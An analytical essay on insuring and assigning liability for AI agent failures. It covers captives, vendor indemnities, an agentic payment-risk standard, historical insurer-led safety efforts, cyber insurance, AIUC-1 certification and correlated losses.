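The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 tested this policy. BP's own insurance company covered $700 million per event, and the disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. BP suspended its dividend, sold assets and survived, which supports the view that a rich enough company can absorb an enormous loss without insurance. But having that much money at stake didn't make BP careful enough to prevent the accident.

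A captive is an insurer owned by the firm it covers, as BP's is. Suppose a group of 40 companies uses agents, and each company pays the captive $50,000 a year. The captive collects $2 million, pays the claims and keeps any profit within the group. It can also buy reinsurance directly. In the United States, a firm generally can't deduct money it sets aside for future losses, but it can sometimes deduct premiums it pays to a captive, if the arrangement shifts and spreads enough risk.

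Without reinsurance, a captive brings in no outside money. If the same faulty agent causes losses at all 40 companies, the group pays for all the losses. A captive therefore helps most with losses that vary from one division to another.

### Promises from vendors

A vendor's indemnity can replace many separate insurance policies. An insurer would have to study how each of 1,000 customers uses an agent, while the vendor already knows much of the agent's failure record. The vendor can also fix a fault for every customer in one update. To stop customers from becoming careless, vendors attach conditions to the indemnity. For example, Microsoft's promise to pay copyright claims applies only if customers use the filters built into its products.

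A vendor that gives every customer the same indemnity may have to pay all of them at once. This matters most if the indemnity has no cap. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors about its uncapped indemnities.

A clause that makes customers reimburse the vendor appears on 233 of 352 platforms, according to ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*. The same contract can make the vendor pay for copyright claims over the agent's output and the customer pay for claims over how it used the agent.

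Service guarantees usually cover much less. When the software company Intercom launched its customer-service agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolved and nothing for the rest. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed the answer or left without asking for more help. Intercom bore the cost of useless answers, but it still earned 99 cents if Fin wrongly promised a customer a $650 refund and the customer left satisfied.

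Posted collateral can cover larger losses, and its cost depends mainly on how long the vendor's money is tied up. Suppose a vendor posts $5,000 that could otherwise earn 10 percent a year. The vendor loses $1.37 in returns on a one-day job and $500 on a one-year job. If 1 percent of jobs fail and each failure costs $5,000, an insurer whose expenses take a quarter of the premium would charge about $67, of which $17 covers those expenses. Collateral is therefore much cheaper than insurance for the one-day job and much more expensive for the one-year job.

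Builders often use performance bonds for longer projects. If the builder fails to finish, the bonding company pays the customer and then tries to recover the money from the builder, so the builder still has most of its incentive to take care. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through users' online accounts, suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to post a bond or carry insurance before they can be certified.

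### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines escrow, collateral and insurance in a set of payment rules called the Agentic Risk Standard. Three of its seven authors work at companies with a commercial interest in payments by agents.

The standard treats jobs differently depending on whether the customer has to hand over money before anyone can check the result. For a slide deck or a report, the customer risks only the fee, so the payment software holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. For a currency trade, the agent also needs the customer's money to trade with, so the customer can buy cover from an underwriter, which may require the agent's provider to post collateral.

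In the paper's example, a customer wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars and puts the agent's $2 fee in escrow. The underwriter asks the customer for a 20-cent premium and the provider for $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the $10 in a way the policy covers, the customer gets the fee back, plus $1 from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. At that premium, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2 percent of such trades fail. If the customer declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the trade can go ahead only after a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

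The distinction works less well when a cheap job can cause expensive harm. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a job that risks only the fee, but also warn that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits. Escrow might have returned Lemkin's fees, but it could not have restored his database. The evaluator also has to recognise bad work, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people without legal training have limited ability to judge legal advice from an AI system. A badly drafted contract could easily pass inspection and cause a loss years later, so the paper recommends liability insurance for these services.

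Hua and colleagues tested the part of the standard that covers customers' money by simulating 5,000 independent jobs. The amount at stake varied widely, with a median of about $55 and an average of about $112. The agents failed 15 percent of the time on average, and each failure lost the customer's whole stake. Customers estimated the risk from an imperfect memory of 100 past jobs, and bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90 percent of the time if the collateral was negligible, but only 10 percent of the time if it equalled the customer's whole stake. When a provider refused, half of the customers went ahead without cover and the rest cancelled.

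When the underwriter knew every job's risk exactly and charged no loading, customers chose cover for 44.6 percent of jobs. Their average loss fell by 61 percent compared with a market without cover, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. With a loading of 10 percent of the expected loss, it finished with $3,419. With a loading of 100 percent it also stayed solvent, but customers chose cover for only 12.6 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 percent.

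The 61 percent figure exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out the premiums customers paid. With no loading, those premiums equal the underwriter's payments on average, so customers as a group pay for that part of their own compensation. They gain overall only from the providers' collateral and from the risky jobs that the collateral requirement prevents. Failures fell by 12 to 23 percent, depending on the loading. The simulated underwriter also kept paying claims in full after its money ran out.

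The insolvency is also weaker evidence than it seems. An underwriter that knows every risk exactly and charges no loading should break even on average, so the $1,412 debt was bad luck in one simulated run, and another run could have ended in profit. The conclusion that underwriters need a loading is still right, because without one their capital rises and falls at random, and a long enough series of losses will use it up.

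Misjudging the risk did far more damage. When the underwriter failed to identify any of the risky jobs, it charged nothing, customers chose cover for 82 percent of jobs, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt. Strong demand for cheap AI insurance can therefore be a sign that it is underpriced.

Hua told Fortune that the standard makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). This holds only while the underwriter can pay. The simulated jobs failed independently, so the results don't cover a fault that hits thousands of trades on the same day. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base their failure rates on real agents, and they consider pricing the risk harder than moving the money.

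### Selling agent work together with liability

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that vendors will eventually compete on such guarantees. They observe that computing power keeps making agents' work cheaper, while checking it still takes scarce time from human experts. Firms will therefore be tempted to use agents' work without checking it. Whether they do depends on how much of the resulting harm they have to pay for.

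In the paper's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on checking so as to minimise

cost of checking + *ℓ* × (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

*L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share of that work the firm can verify, *τ* is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want, and *ℓ* is what the firm pays for each unit of harmful work. If *ℓ* is close to zero, the firm spends as little as possible on checking.

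Suppose an agent prepares tax returns at a cost of $2 each, and 2 percent of them contain an error that costs the customer $2,000. An accountant's review costs $30 and reduces the error rate to 0.2 percent. If the vendor pays for all losses, its average cost per return is $42 without the review and $36 with it, so it pays for the review. If the vendor pays for only a tenth of each loss, its average cost is $6 without the review and $32.40 with it, so it skips the review and customers bear most of the losses.

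Suppose a third vendor has a large archive of corrected returns, which lets it check each return for $10 and reduce the error rate to 0.3 percent. It can accept full liability at an average cost of $18 per return, half the cost of relying on the accountant. Catalini and colleagues think such vendors will win once vendors have to pay for failures, and that the product will then be the indemnified outcome rather than the agent.

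The vendor also needs capital. If it prepares 100,000 returns a year with an error rate of 0.3 percent, it pays out $600,000 in an average year, but a fault that spoiled every return would cost $200 million. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the best experts to gather in a few firms with large balance sheets, which they call "underwriters of record". This part of their prediction seems less certain because a small vendor with a good checking system could buy insurance instead, as some did for copyright claims.

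The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that markets on their own will make vendors liable. Catalini and colleagues want governments to do this through measures such as strict liability and mandatory insurance. They also warn that vendors may check one AI system with another that has the same blind spots, which would make the checking look better than it is.

Large customers may provide some of the pressure on vendors to accept liability. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. If enough banks admitted only agents whose vendors accepted liability, vendors would have a commercial reason to accept it even without a new law. A dental clinic or a small shop has much less bargaining power.

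### How AI laboratories pay their legal bills

The leading AI laboratories already carry most of their legal risk themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. One person said the figure was much lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential legal losses (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed forming a captive insurer. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

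OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Even the higher estimate of its insurance cover was only 0.5 percent of that sum.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the largest legal claim a laboratory is known to have paid, but the authors sued over Anthropic's downloading of millions of pirated books, not over an agent failure. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training a model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It is useful evidence of how a laboratory pays a large bill, but not of how often agents fail or how much their failures cost.

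Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole settlement. By the time Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The whole settlement was about 1.1 percent of that.

A laboratory with this much money can pay for almost any ordinary agent failure, and it has a reason to prevent failures because it would pay for them. But Anthropic hasn't reserved the money for victims, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. A captive insurer with its own capital would give claimants more security than a promise to pay from general funds.

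Anthropic doesn't claim that it could cover every loss, and it warns in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. It is consistent with what Aon said about capacity a year earlier.

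### What shareholders can diversify

When a firm pays for an agent failure from its own funds, its shareholders bear most of the loss. Suppose a pension fund has 1 percent of its money in a company worth $10 billion, and an agent failure costs the company $500 million. The company loses 5 percent of its value, and the fund loses 0.05 percent. If the company collapsed, the fund would lose only 1 percent, and it might recover some of this if customers moved to a competitor whose shares it also owned.

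Such a shareholder gains little from having the company pay an insurer's loading. In *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance* (1982), the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith argued that large companies have other reasons to buy insurance: to reduce the expected costs of bankruptcy, to use insurers' skill in handling claims, and to protect employees, customers and suppliers who cannot spread their risks as shareholders can, such as an engineer who depends on one job.

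Diversification doesn't protect shareholders from a shock that hits all AI companies at once, such as a disaster that leads governments to restrict agents everywhere. Other companies expect to receive the $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. If a shock left Anthropic unable to pay, cloud providers, chipmakers and the lenders that finance data centres would also lose money. The pension fund probably owns shares in many of them. If it had 30 percent of its money in companies that depend on AI and their shares fell by half, it would lose 15 percent, 300 times what it lost from the single accident.

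Investors usually demand a higher return for risks they can't diversify away. This raises the cost of capital for AI companies, but if investors can't tell which company is likely to cause the shock, it rises for careful and careless companies alike. A company that spends $1 billion to make an industry-wide disaster less likely also shares the benefit with its competitors. Shareholders therefore give a company a stronger reason to prevent its own lawsuits than to prevent an industry-wide crisis.

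Investors also have no financial reason to care about harm to the public unless it affects the value of their investments. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. In the extreme case, nobody would be left to sue if AI wiped out humanity, as Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*.

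### Do share prices fall after agent incidents?

If investors expect agent failures to be costly, a company's shares should fall when a failure becomes public, and managers who own shares will want to prevent the next one. An analyst named Rolfes takes roughly this view in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, describing agent failures as an operational risk that grows as agents gain autonomy and access to real systems.

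The best-known incidents can't show whether AI agent failures affect a company's share price, because Replit, OpenAI and Hugging Face were all private companies. Air Canada is publicly traded, but its loss of C$812 was far too small to affect its share price.

Incidents at other listed companies are hard to interpret. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. But Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting mostly to the competition. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks after it released a faulty update in July 2024, then recovered within months. Its contracts limited what most customers could claim, so investors were probably more worried about lost business than about lawsuits. This is encouraging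 for the optimists, since it suggests that a firm can lose market value over a failure even when its legal liability is limited. But CrowdStrike's failure came from ordinary software, and it was exceptionally large and public.

Research on cyberattacks suggests a smaller effect in more typical cases. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (2021), Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that companies lost about 1 percent of their market value when attackers stole consumers' financial information. Other attacks had no clear effect on market value.

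A similar effect from agent failures would be hard to detect. If failures typically cost a $10 billion company $50 million, or 0.5 percent of its value, and its shares normally moved by about 2 percent a day, a researcher could learn almost nothing from one incident. The researcher would need about 64 such incidents at different companies to distinguish the average fall from ordinary price movements, and more if other news often arrived on the same day.

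Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over government bonds, should react even less. Lenders lose money only if a company can't repay them, and a 0.5 percent loss hardly changes the chance of that. Spreads do react when a loss threatens the company's survival. In June 2010 the annual cost of insuring BP's debt against default rose from well under 1 percent of the amount covered to more than 5 percent.

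Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes an application to list its shares on Nasdaq. Once the shares trade, their price will show within minutes how investors react to failures of the company's agents, although researchers will still have to separate those reactions from reactions to other AI news.

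## Whether insurers make technology safer

To make AI agents safer overall, an insurer has to do more than undo the moral hazard that its own cover creates.

An insurer can require safeguards and still leave a firm less careful than it was without insurance. Suppose an uninsured firm spends $100,000 a year on safeguards for its agent. After buying cover it cuts this to $40,000, and its insurer then requires safeguards that bring it back up to $80,000. The insurer has added $40,000 of safeguards, but the firm spends $20,000 less than it did before. If the firm had so little to lose that it spent only $50,000 when uninsured, the same insurer would have raised its spending by $30,000. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this second outcome a "net regulatory effect" and expects it mainly where competition, overconfidence or a lack of assets had already made firms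 careless.

### How an insurer can prevent losses

The dental software firm's insurer would have had several chances to prevent the leak. Before selling the policy, it could have found out that the agent could both read patients' records and post files publicly. It could have refused cover until the firm separated those abilities, or offered a discount for doing so. During the year, it could have watched the agent's logs. After paying the claim, it could have warned its other customers to help prevent similar leaks.

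In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often improve safety more effectively than governments, because insurers have better information about risk and competition makes misjudging it costly. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that a discount is more flexible than a rule. If a safeguard earns an $8,000 discount, a firm that can install it for $3,000 will do so, and a firm that would have to spend $15,000 won't. A rule would force both to install it.

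Insurers can also reward precautions that mostly help other people. A car thief can't tell which cars contain a hidden Lojack transmitter, so each transmitter protects other cars too. The owner has no reason to pay for that benefit, but an insurer that covers many of the other cars does. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers' discounts for Lojack often reach 20 percent.

### When prevention pays the insurer

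Once an insurer has collected the premium, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing a claim. But most policies last a year, and many safeguards last longer. Suppose a safeguard costs $20,000 and prevents $12,000 of losses a year for five years. It is well worth buying, but an insurer that pays for it saves only $12,000 before the policy ends. The customer can then take its safer agent to a competitor that offers a lower premium and has paid nothing towards the safeguard.

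The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make this one of their main objections to relying on insurers for safety, as Trout recounts. Swiss evidence fits their view, since public insurers with a monopoly on buildings insurance in their canton invest more in preventing fires than insurers that compete.

Insurers as a group can gain from higher risk. If they charge 40 percent more than expected losses, they collect an extra $12,000 when expected losses are $30,000, but only $6,000 when they are $15,000. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers may therefore help keep risks high. In their example, insurers pay ransoms to hackers, the hackers use the money for more attacks, and more firms buy cyber insurance. Competition limits this, because an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can undercut the others. The worry is more serious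 when insurers act together, for instance in lobbying.

A liability insurer can also reduce its payouts by hiring lawyers. Suppose an insurer's customers cause ten accidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm, and victims win six of the ten cases. For the same money, the insurer could buy safeguards that prevent two accidents or lawyers who win two more cases. The safeguards would save it $1.2 million on average, because victims would have won only 60% of the prevented cases. The lawyers would save it $2 million without preventing any harm.

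Under strict liability, victims would win all ten cases, so the safeguards would save $2 million and the lawyers would save little or nothing. Trout therefore wants clearer and stricter liability for catastrophic AI harms. He adds that courts often judge negligence by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry might then bring lagging companies up to the usual standard but oppose raising it, since a higher standard would make more of its customers liable.

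An insurer that excludes AI from its policies avoids paying for the losses AI causes but doesn't prevent them. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal", and the phrase fits when an exclusion makes a firm give up its agent. A firm that keeps its agent without cover at least has a strong reason to be careful, because it would bear the losses itself.

### Boilers and electrical equipment

In April 1865, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. A year later, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors looked for corroded plates and faulty valves, and the company often spent more on inspections than on claims. Boilers suited this approach because an inspector can see many defects before they cause an explosion, and repairing a plate costs far less than rebuilding a factory.

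Low losses among insured boilers don't prove that inspections prevented explosions. If an insurer examines 1,000 boilers and turns away the worst 100, its customers will have few explosions even if the rejected 100 keep running uninsured. Inspections prevent explosions only if owners repair or replace their boilers to get cover. Many probably did, since Hartford's inspectors reported thousands of dangerous defects a year.

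Hundreds of American boilers still exploded every year in the early 1900s. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon made boiler safety rules compulsory. Mechanical engineers then wrote a national code. Electric motors also replaced steam engines in many factories, so insurers deserve only part of the credit for the later drop in explosions.

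Electricity also caused fires. In 1894, with insurers' support, William Merrill set up a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Merrill was an electrical inspector who had come to Chicago to examine the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. One laboratory tested products for the whole industry, so no insurer had to pay alone for research that its competitors could use. Trout and colleagues report that insurers came to use UL's mark to decide whether to cover a product, and that the mark later became part of the law.

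Nobody has a good estimate of how many fires UL prevented. Electrical fires became more common as electricity spread, but electric lamps also replaced gas and oil flames, which had caused fires too. Still, UL's testing very likely prevented some fires, because it found specific faults that manufacturers had to fix before they could sell their products widely.

### Car crash tests

The founders of AIUC credit American car insurers with contributing to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Their main example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded in 1959, after most of that fall had already happened. The United States had about 24 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1921, about 5 by 1959 and about 1.5 in 2000. Seat belts, better roads, better emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed to the 70 percent fall after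 1959.

The institute's individual crash tests provide much better evidence. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars performed acceptably. Carmakers soon redesigned their cars to pass, but in 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with its top rating in the driver's-side test and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one did as well on that side.

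The difference between the driver's and passenger's sides is strong evidence that the test caused the improvements, because better steel or a general interest in safety would have helped passengers too. Some manufacturers improved only what the institute measured, which is also a danger for anyone who certifies AI agents. The institute began rating the passenger's side the following year.

The ratings also seem to predict deaths in real crashes. In an earlier study of its side-impact test, the institute found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with the best rating were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst. The study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, but careful drivers may still have chosen the safer cars.

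Insurers also helped bring in airbags. When the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. State Farm was the largest American car insurer, so it could expect to keep more of the savings on injury claims than any competitor.

### Deaths under anaesthesia

In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, which studies malpractice claims that insurers have finished handling. Its reviewers found that about a third of the claims involved breathing problems, and judged that better monitoring could have prevented most of those. Anaesthetists now routinely measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, using a sensor on the finger, and the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

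By the usual estimate, deaths caused by anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to about 1 in 100,000. Trout and colleagues say the project helped to reduce deaths sharply while expanding the supply of insurance. The project can't have started the improvement alone, because the society adopted its monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published much. Those standards followed earlier ones at Harvard's teaching hospitals, whose jointly owned insurer had noticed that anaesthetists made up a small share of the doctors it covered but accounted for a much larger share of its payouts.

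Better drugs and training also made anaesthesia safer, and the size of the improvement is disputed. In *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002), the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse found a rate of about 1 death in 13,000 in recent hospital data and argued that researchers had compared figures based on different definitions. A Danish-led trial of finger sensors in 20,802 patients found no clear reduction in deaths or complications. But at 1 death in 10,000, anaesthesia would have killed only about two of those patients even without the sensors, so the trial was far too small to show whether the sensors prevent deaths.

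The project probably helped by showing doctors which accidents kept happening and giving them a reason to adopt the new monitors. Insurers supplied the records, and a professional society with the authority to change practice did much of the other work. Agent developers have no comparable society. They could share their claims records in the same way, but a model's typical failures may change faster than an anaesthetist's.

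### Fuel tanks and monitored drivers

A change in how Michigan paid to clean up fuel tank leaks comes closer to an experiment. Until the mid-1990s, a state fund covered this cost for petrol stations' underground tanks, and stations with old tanks paid no more than stations with new ones. When the fund ran out of money, stations turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, compared with nearby states that kept their funds.

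This is good evidence that prices based on risk can make firms more careful. But the private insurers took over from a fund that gave stations almost no reason to replace an old tank. A comparison with stations that had to pay for their own leaks might have given a different result. A tank's age and construction are also much easier to check than an agent's permissions.

Car insurers have achieved something similar by monitoring how people drive. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in exchange for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer. He also cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found that more drivers buying insurance led to more road deaths. Both findings can hold because ordinary car insurance can make people less careful, while close monitoring makes them more careful.

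Trout interprets the research on pollution insurance similarly. Insurance for small, frequent releases sometimes seems to make firms more careless, while insurance for rare disasters tends to make them safer. If this holds for agents, a deployer should keep paying for its agent's mistaken refunds itself and insure against the exposure of its customer records.

### What cyber insurers changed

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, since it also covers software that changes quickly and failures that firms prefer to keep quiet. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance did little to reduce the risk of attacks. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed how firms had set up their defences, and mostly based premiums on revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security often paid no less. An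 insurer that looked more closely risked losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions.

Ransomware then caught insurers by surprise. Their loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) rose from about 32 percent in 2017 to about two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. Many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers also began to demand defences, especially multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and software that detects attacks on individual computers.

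Loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers price cyber risk well overall, and treats the bad years as an unforeseen effect of the pandemic. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019.

The recovery is also weak evidence that security improved. If claims stay at $65 million while premiums double from $100 million to $200 million, the loss ratio halves even if no attacks were prevented.

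Comparing insurers might be more informative, since an insurer that prevented attacks should have had lower losses than its competitors. In 2020 the loss ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurers ranged from about 24 to 114 percent, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. But luck can also cause large differences. An insurer that collects $20 million in premiums and expects ten claims of $1 million has an expected loss ratio of 50 percent, but its actual ratio could vary from about 20 to 80 percent from year to year by chance. Luck is a weaker explanation for the largest insurers because they have more claims. Still, some of them may have had lower losses because they avoided hospitals and other frequent targets, not because they prevented attacks.

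Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. They probably did speed up its adoption, since many firms could not renew their policies without it. But New York's financial regulator had required it from 2018, and large software companies were also promoting it.

Insurers insisted on multi-factor authentication, which may not have been the best defence to require. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims. Firms that had tightened their systems' settings and removed unneeded functions were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, while firms with thorough multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely. Firms that do one thing well usually do others well too, so neither number measures the effect of a single defence. Still, insurers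 had demanded multi-factor authentication before anyone had published such a comparison.

Cyber insurers had trouble learning from their own claims, partly because of their lawyers. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to supervise the investigation. The lawyer may discourage investigators from writing down which defences failed, because victims could use the report in court. Trout accepts this criticism, and considers using lawyers to limit liability instead of reducing harm the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail.

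CSIS says that cyber insurance underwriters' demands determined what corporate security looked like, but also that the market matured without any way of verifying that firms met those demands. The claims are in tension, though both can be true if firms did what the questionnaires asked but often did it badly.

### The dispute over AI

Abraham and Schwarcz think that most of what people call loss prevention by insurers only offsets carelessness that insurance itself created. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to struggle even more with AI than with cyberattacks, because firms need not report most incidents, the systems are complex and few people agree on which safeguards work. They fear that insurers will demand safeguards that help in court but don't make agents safer. They make an exception for risks such as driverless car crashes, which are visible and common enough for insurers to count.

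In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information, and they agree on a few basic defences. Trout works for AIUC but did this research before joining, and AIUC did not pay for it.

His reply is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. An insurer can rely on a spending limit without any claims data, but it needs data to know whether a filter for blocking malicious instructions stops half of attacks or a tenth. Outside scans also can't detect an agent's permissions.

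Trout also argues that even crude premiums can help, because they rise with the amount of business a firm does and so discourage it from deploying AI too widely. But this works poorly if the insurer charges by revenue, because a company can then go from 10 agents to 10,000 without paying more until its sales grow.

People in the industry also told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Specialist AI policies have limits of $50 million or less, so a large general insurer may not look closely at a customer seeking cover of that size. A specialist such as AIUC has more reason to do so, and even the sceptics agree that specialists and mutual insurers can be good at preventing losses.

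The two sides disagree less about policy than about insurance. Both want companies to disclose more about their incidents and safeguards, and both welcomed California's 2025 transparency law for large AI developers. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments waited two decades too long to require reports of cyberattacks because officials assumed insurers would collect the data. This criticism seems sound whichever side is right about insurers, because a firm with no claim to file has no reason to tell its insurer about near misses.

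### AIUC-1 and its audits

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, is the most developed attempt to do for AI what UL did for electrical equipment. Its requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. For example, vendors must restrict which tools an agent can use, have outsiders test how often it makes things up, and plan how they will respond to a failure. An accredited auditor, such as Schellman, checks the vendor's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. A certificate lasts a year, but the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

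The frequent tests improve on an annual questionnaire and partly address the problem of changing models. But if the developer replaces the model a week after a test, customers may use an untested agent for almost three months.

Trout and colleagues expect a standard to speed up underwriting, show firms what to fix, and give courts a benchmark for reasonable care. That benchmark could reduce lawsuits without reducing harm, the outcome Schwarcz and Wolff fear. If a certified vendor's agent leaks patients' records, the certificate may help the vendor show that it was not negligent, and the patients may recover less.

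Nobody has yet published evidence that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. Rare failures would take many agents or a long time to compare. If 2 percent of uncertified agents and 1 percent of certified ones had a serious failure each year, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Careful vendors are also more likely to apply for certification, so certified agents, like the boilers Hartford insured, might fail less often even if the audits or inspections changed nothing.

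AIUC could learn more quickly from small mistakes. If it certified applicants in random order, it could compare the error rates of agents that had been through the process with those still waiting. If each agent made 50 mistakes a year, a hundred agents in each group would be more than enough to detect a fall of one-fifth. The comparison would show whether the audits lead vendors to fix anything, though not whether certification prevents disasters.

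### Who chooses the certifier

Some lawmakers want private organisations to certify AI developers, whether or not the developers are insured. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes several such plans. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to have licensed verifiers audit their risk management. A Connecticut law lets a state agency approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme, and their certificates would help companies in court. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have gone further and shielded certified developers from some lawsuits.

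Under these plans, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier, like a strict cyber insurer, could lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Supporters answer that the government would license verifiers and could remove bad ones, but it would first have to detect their poor audits.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this conflict of interest matters a great deal. Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and that the plants then polluted less. Because these changes were made together,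 the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that ignored dangers would eventually lose its own money. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophic risks at the few leading developers, with cover of about $2 billion or more. He would also bar developers from using captives, which are insurers they own, because they would be assessing themselves.

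When disasters are rare, an insurer could skip inspections for a long time before facing a claim. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, its insurer would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a claim, and could meanwhile undercut stricter competitors. Trout would therefore accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength. An insurer with that rating would be more likely to be able to pay, but a regulator might still have to check some of its inspections, as Duflo and colleagues did with the auditors.

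## When many agents fail at once

An insurer that inspects every customer carefully can still go bankrupt if one cause produces claims from all of them in the same week. Its survival depends on how often failures happen and whether they happen together.

### Ten thousand policies

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy and $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, about 100 occur in an average year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is

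√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

In the worst year out of 200, the insurer pays for only about 127 losses. It therefore needs about $27 million of capital on top of the expected claims. If investors want a 10 percent return, that capital adds $270 to each premium.

Now suppose that half of each policy's risk comes from one shared shock, such as a faulty update to a model that all 10,000 customers use. The shock has a 0.5 percent chance of happening in any year, and when it happens every customer loses $1 million. Each customer also has a 0.5 percent chance of a separate loss. The expected total is still almost exactly $100 million a year, but the insurer pays about $50 million in 199 years out of 200 and $10 billion in the other. To survive that year it needs about $9.9 billion of capital, which adds $99,000 to each premium. Few customers would pay $109,000 to insure against an expected loss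 of $10,000.

The insurer probably wouldn't see this risk in its claims records. It has a 95 percent chance of going ten years without the shock, and in those years losses would look independent and half as common as they really are.

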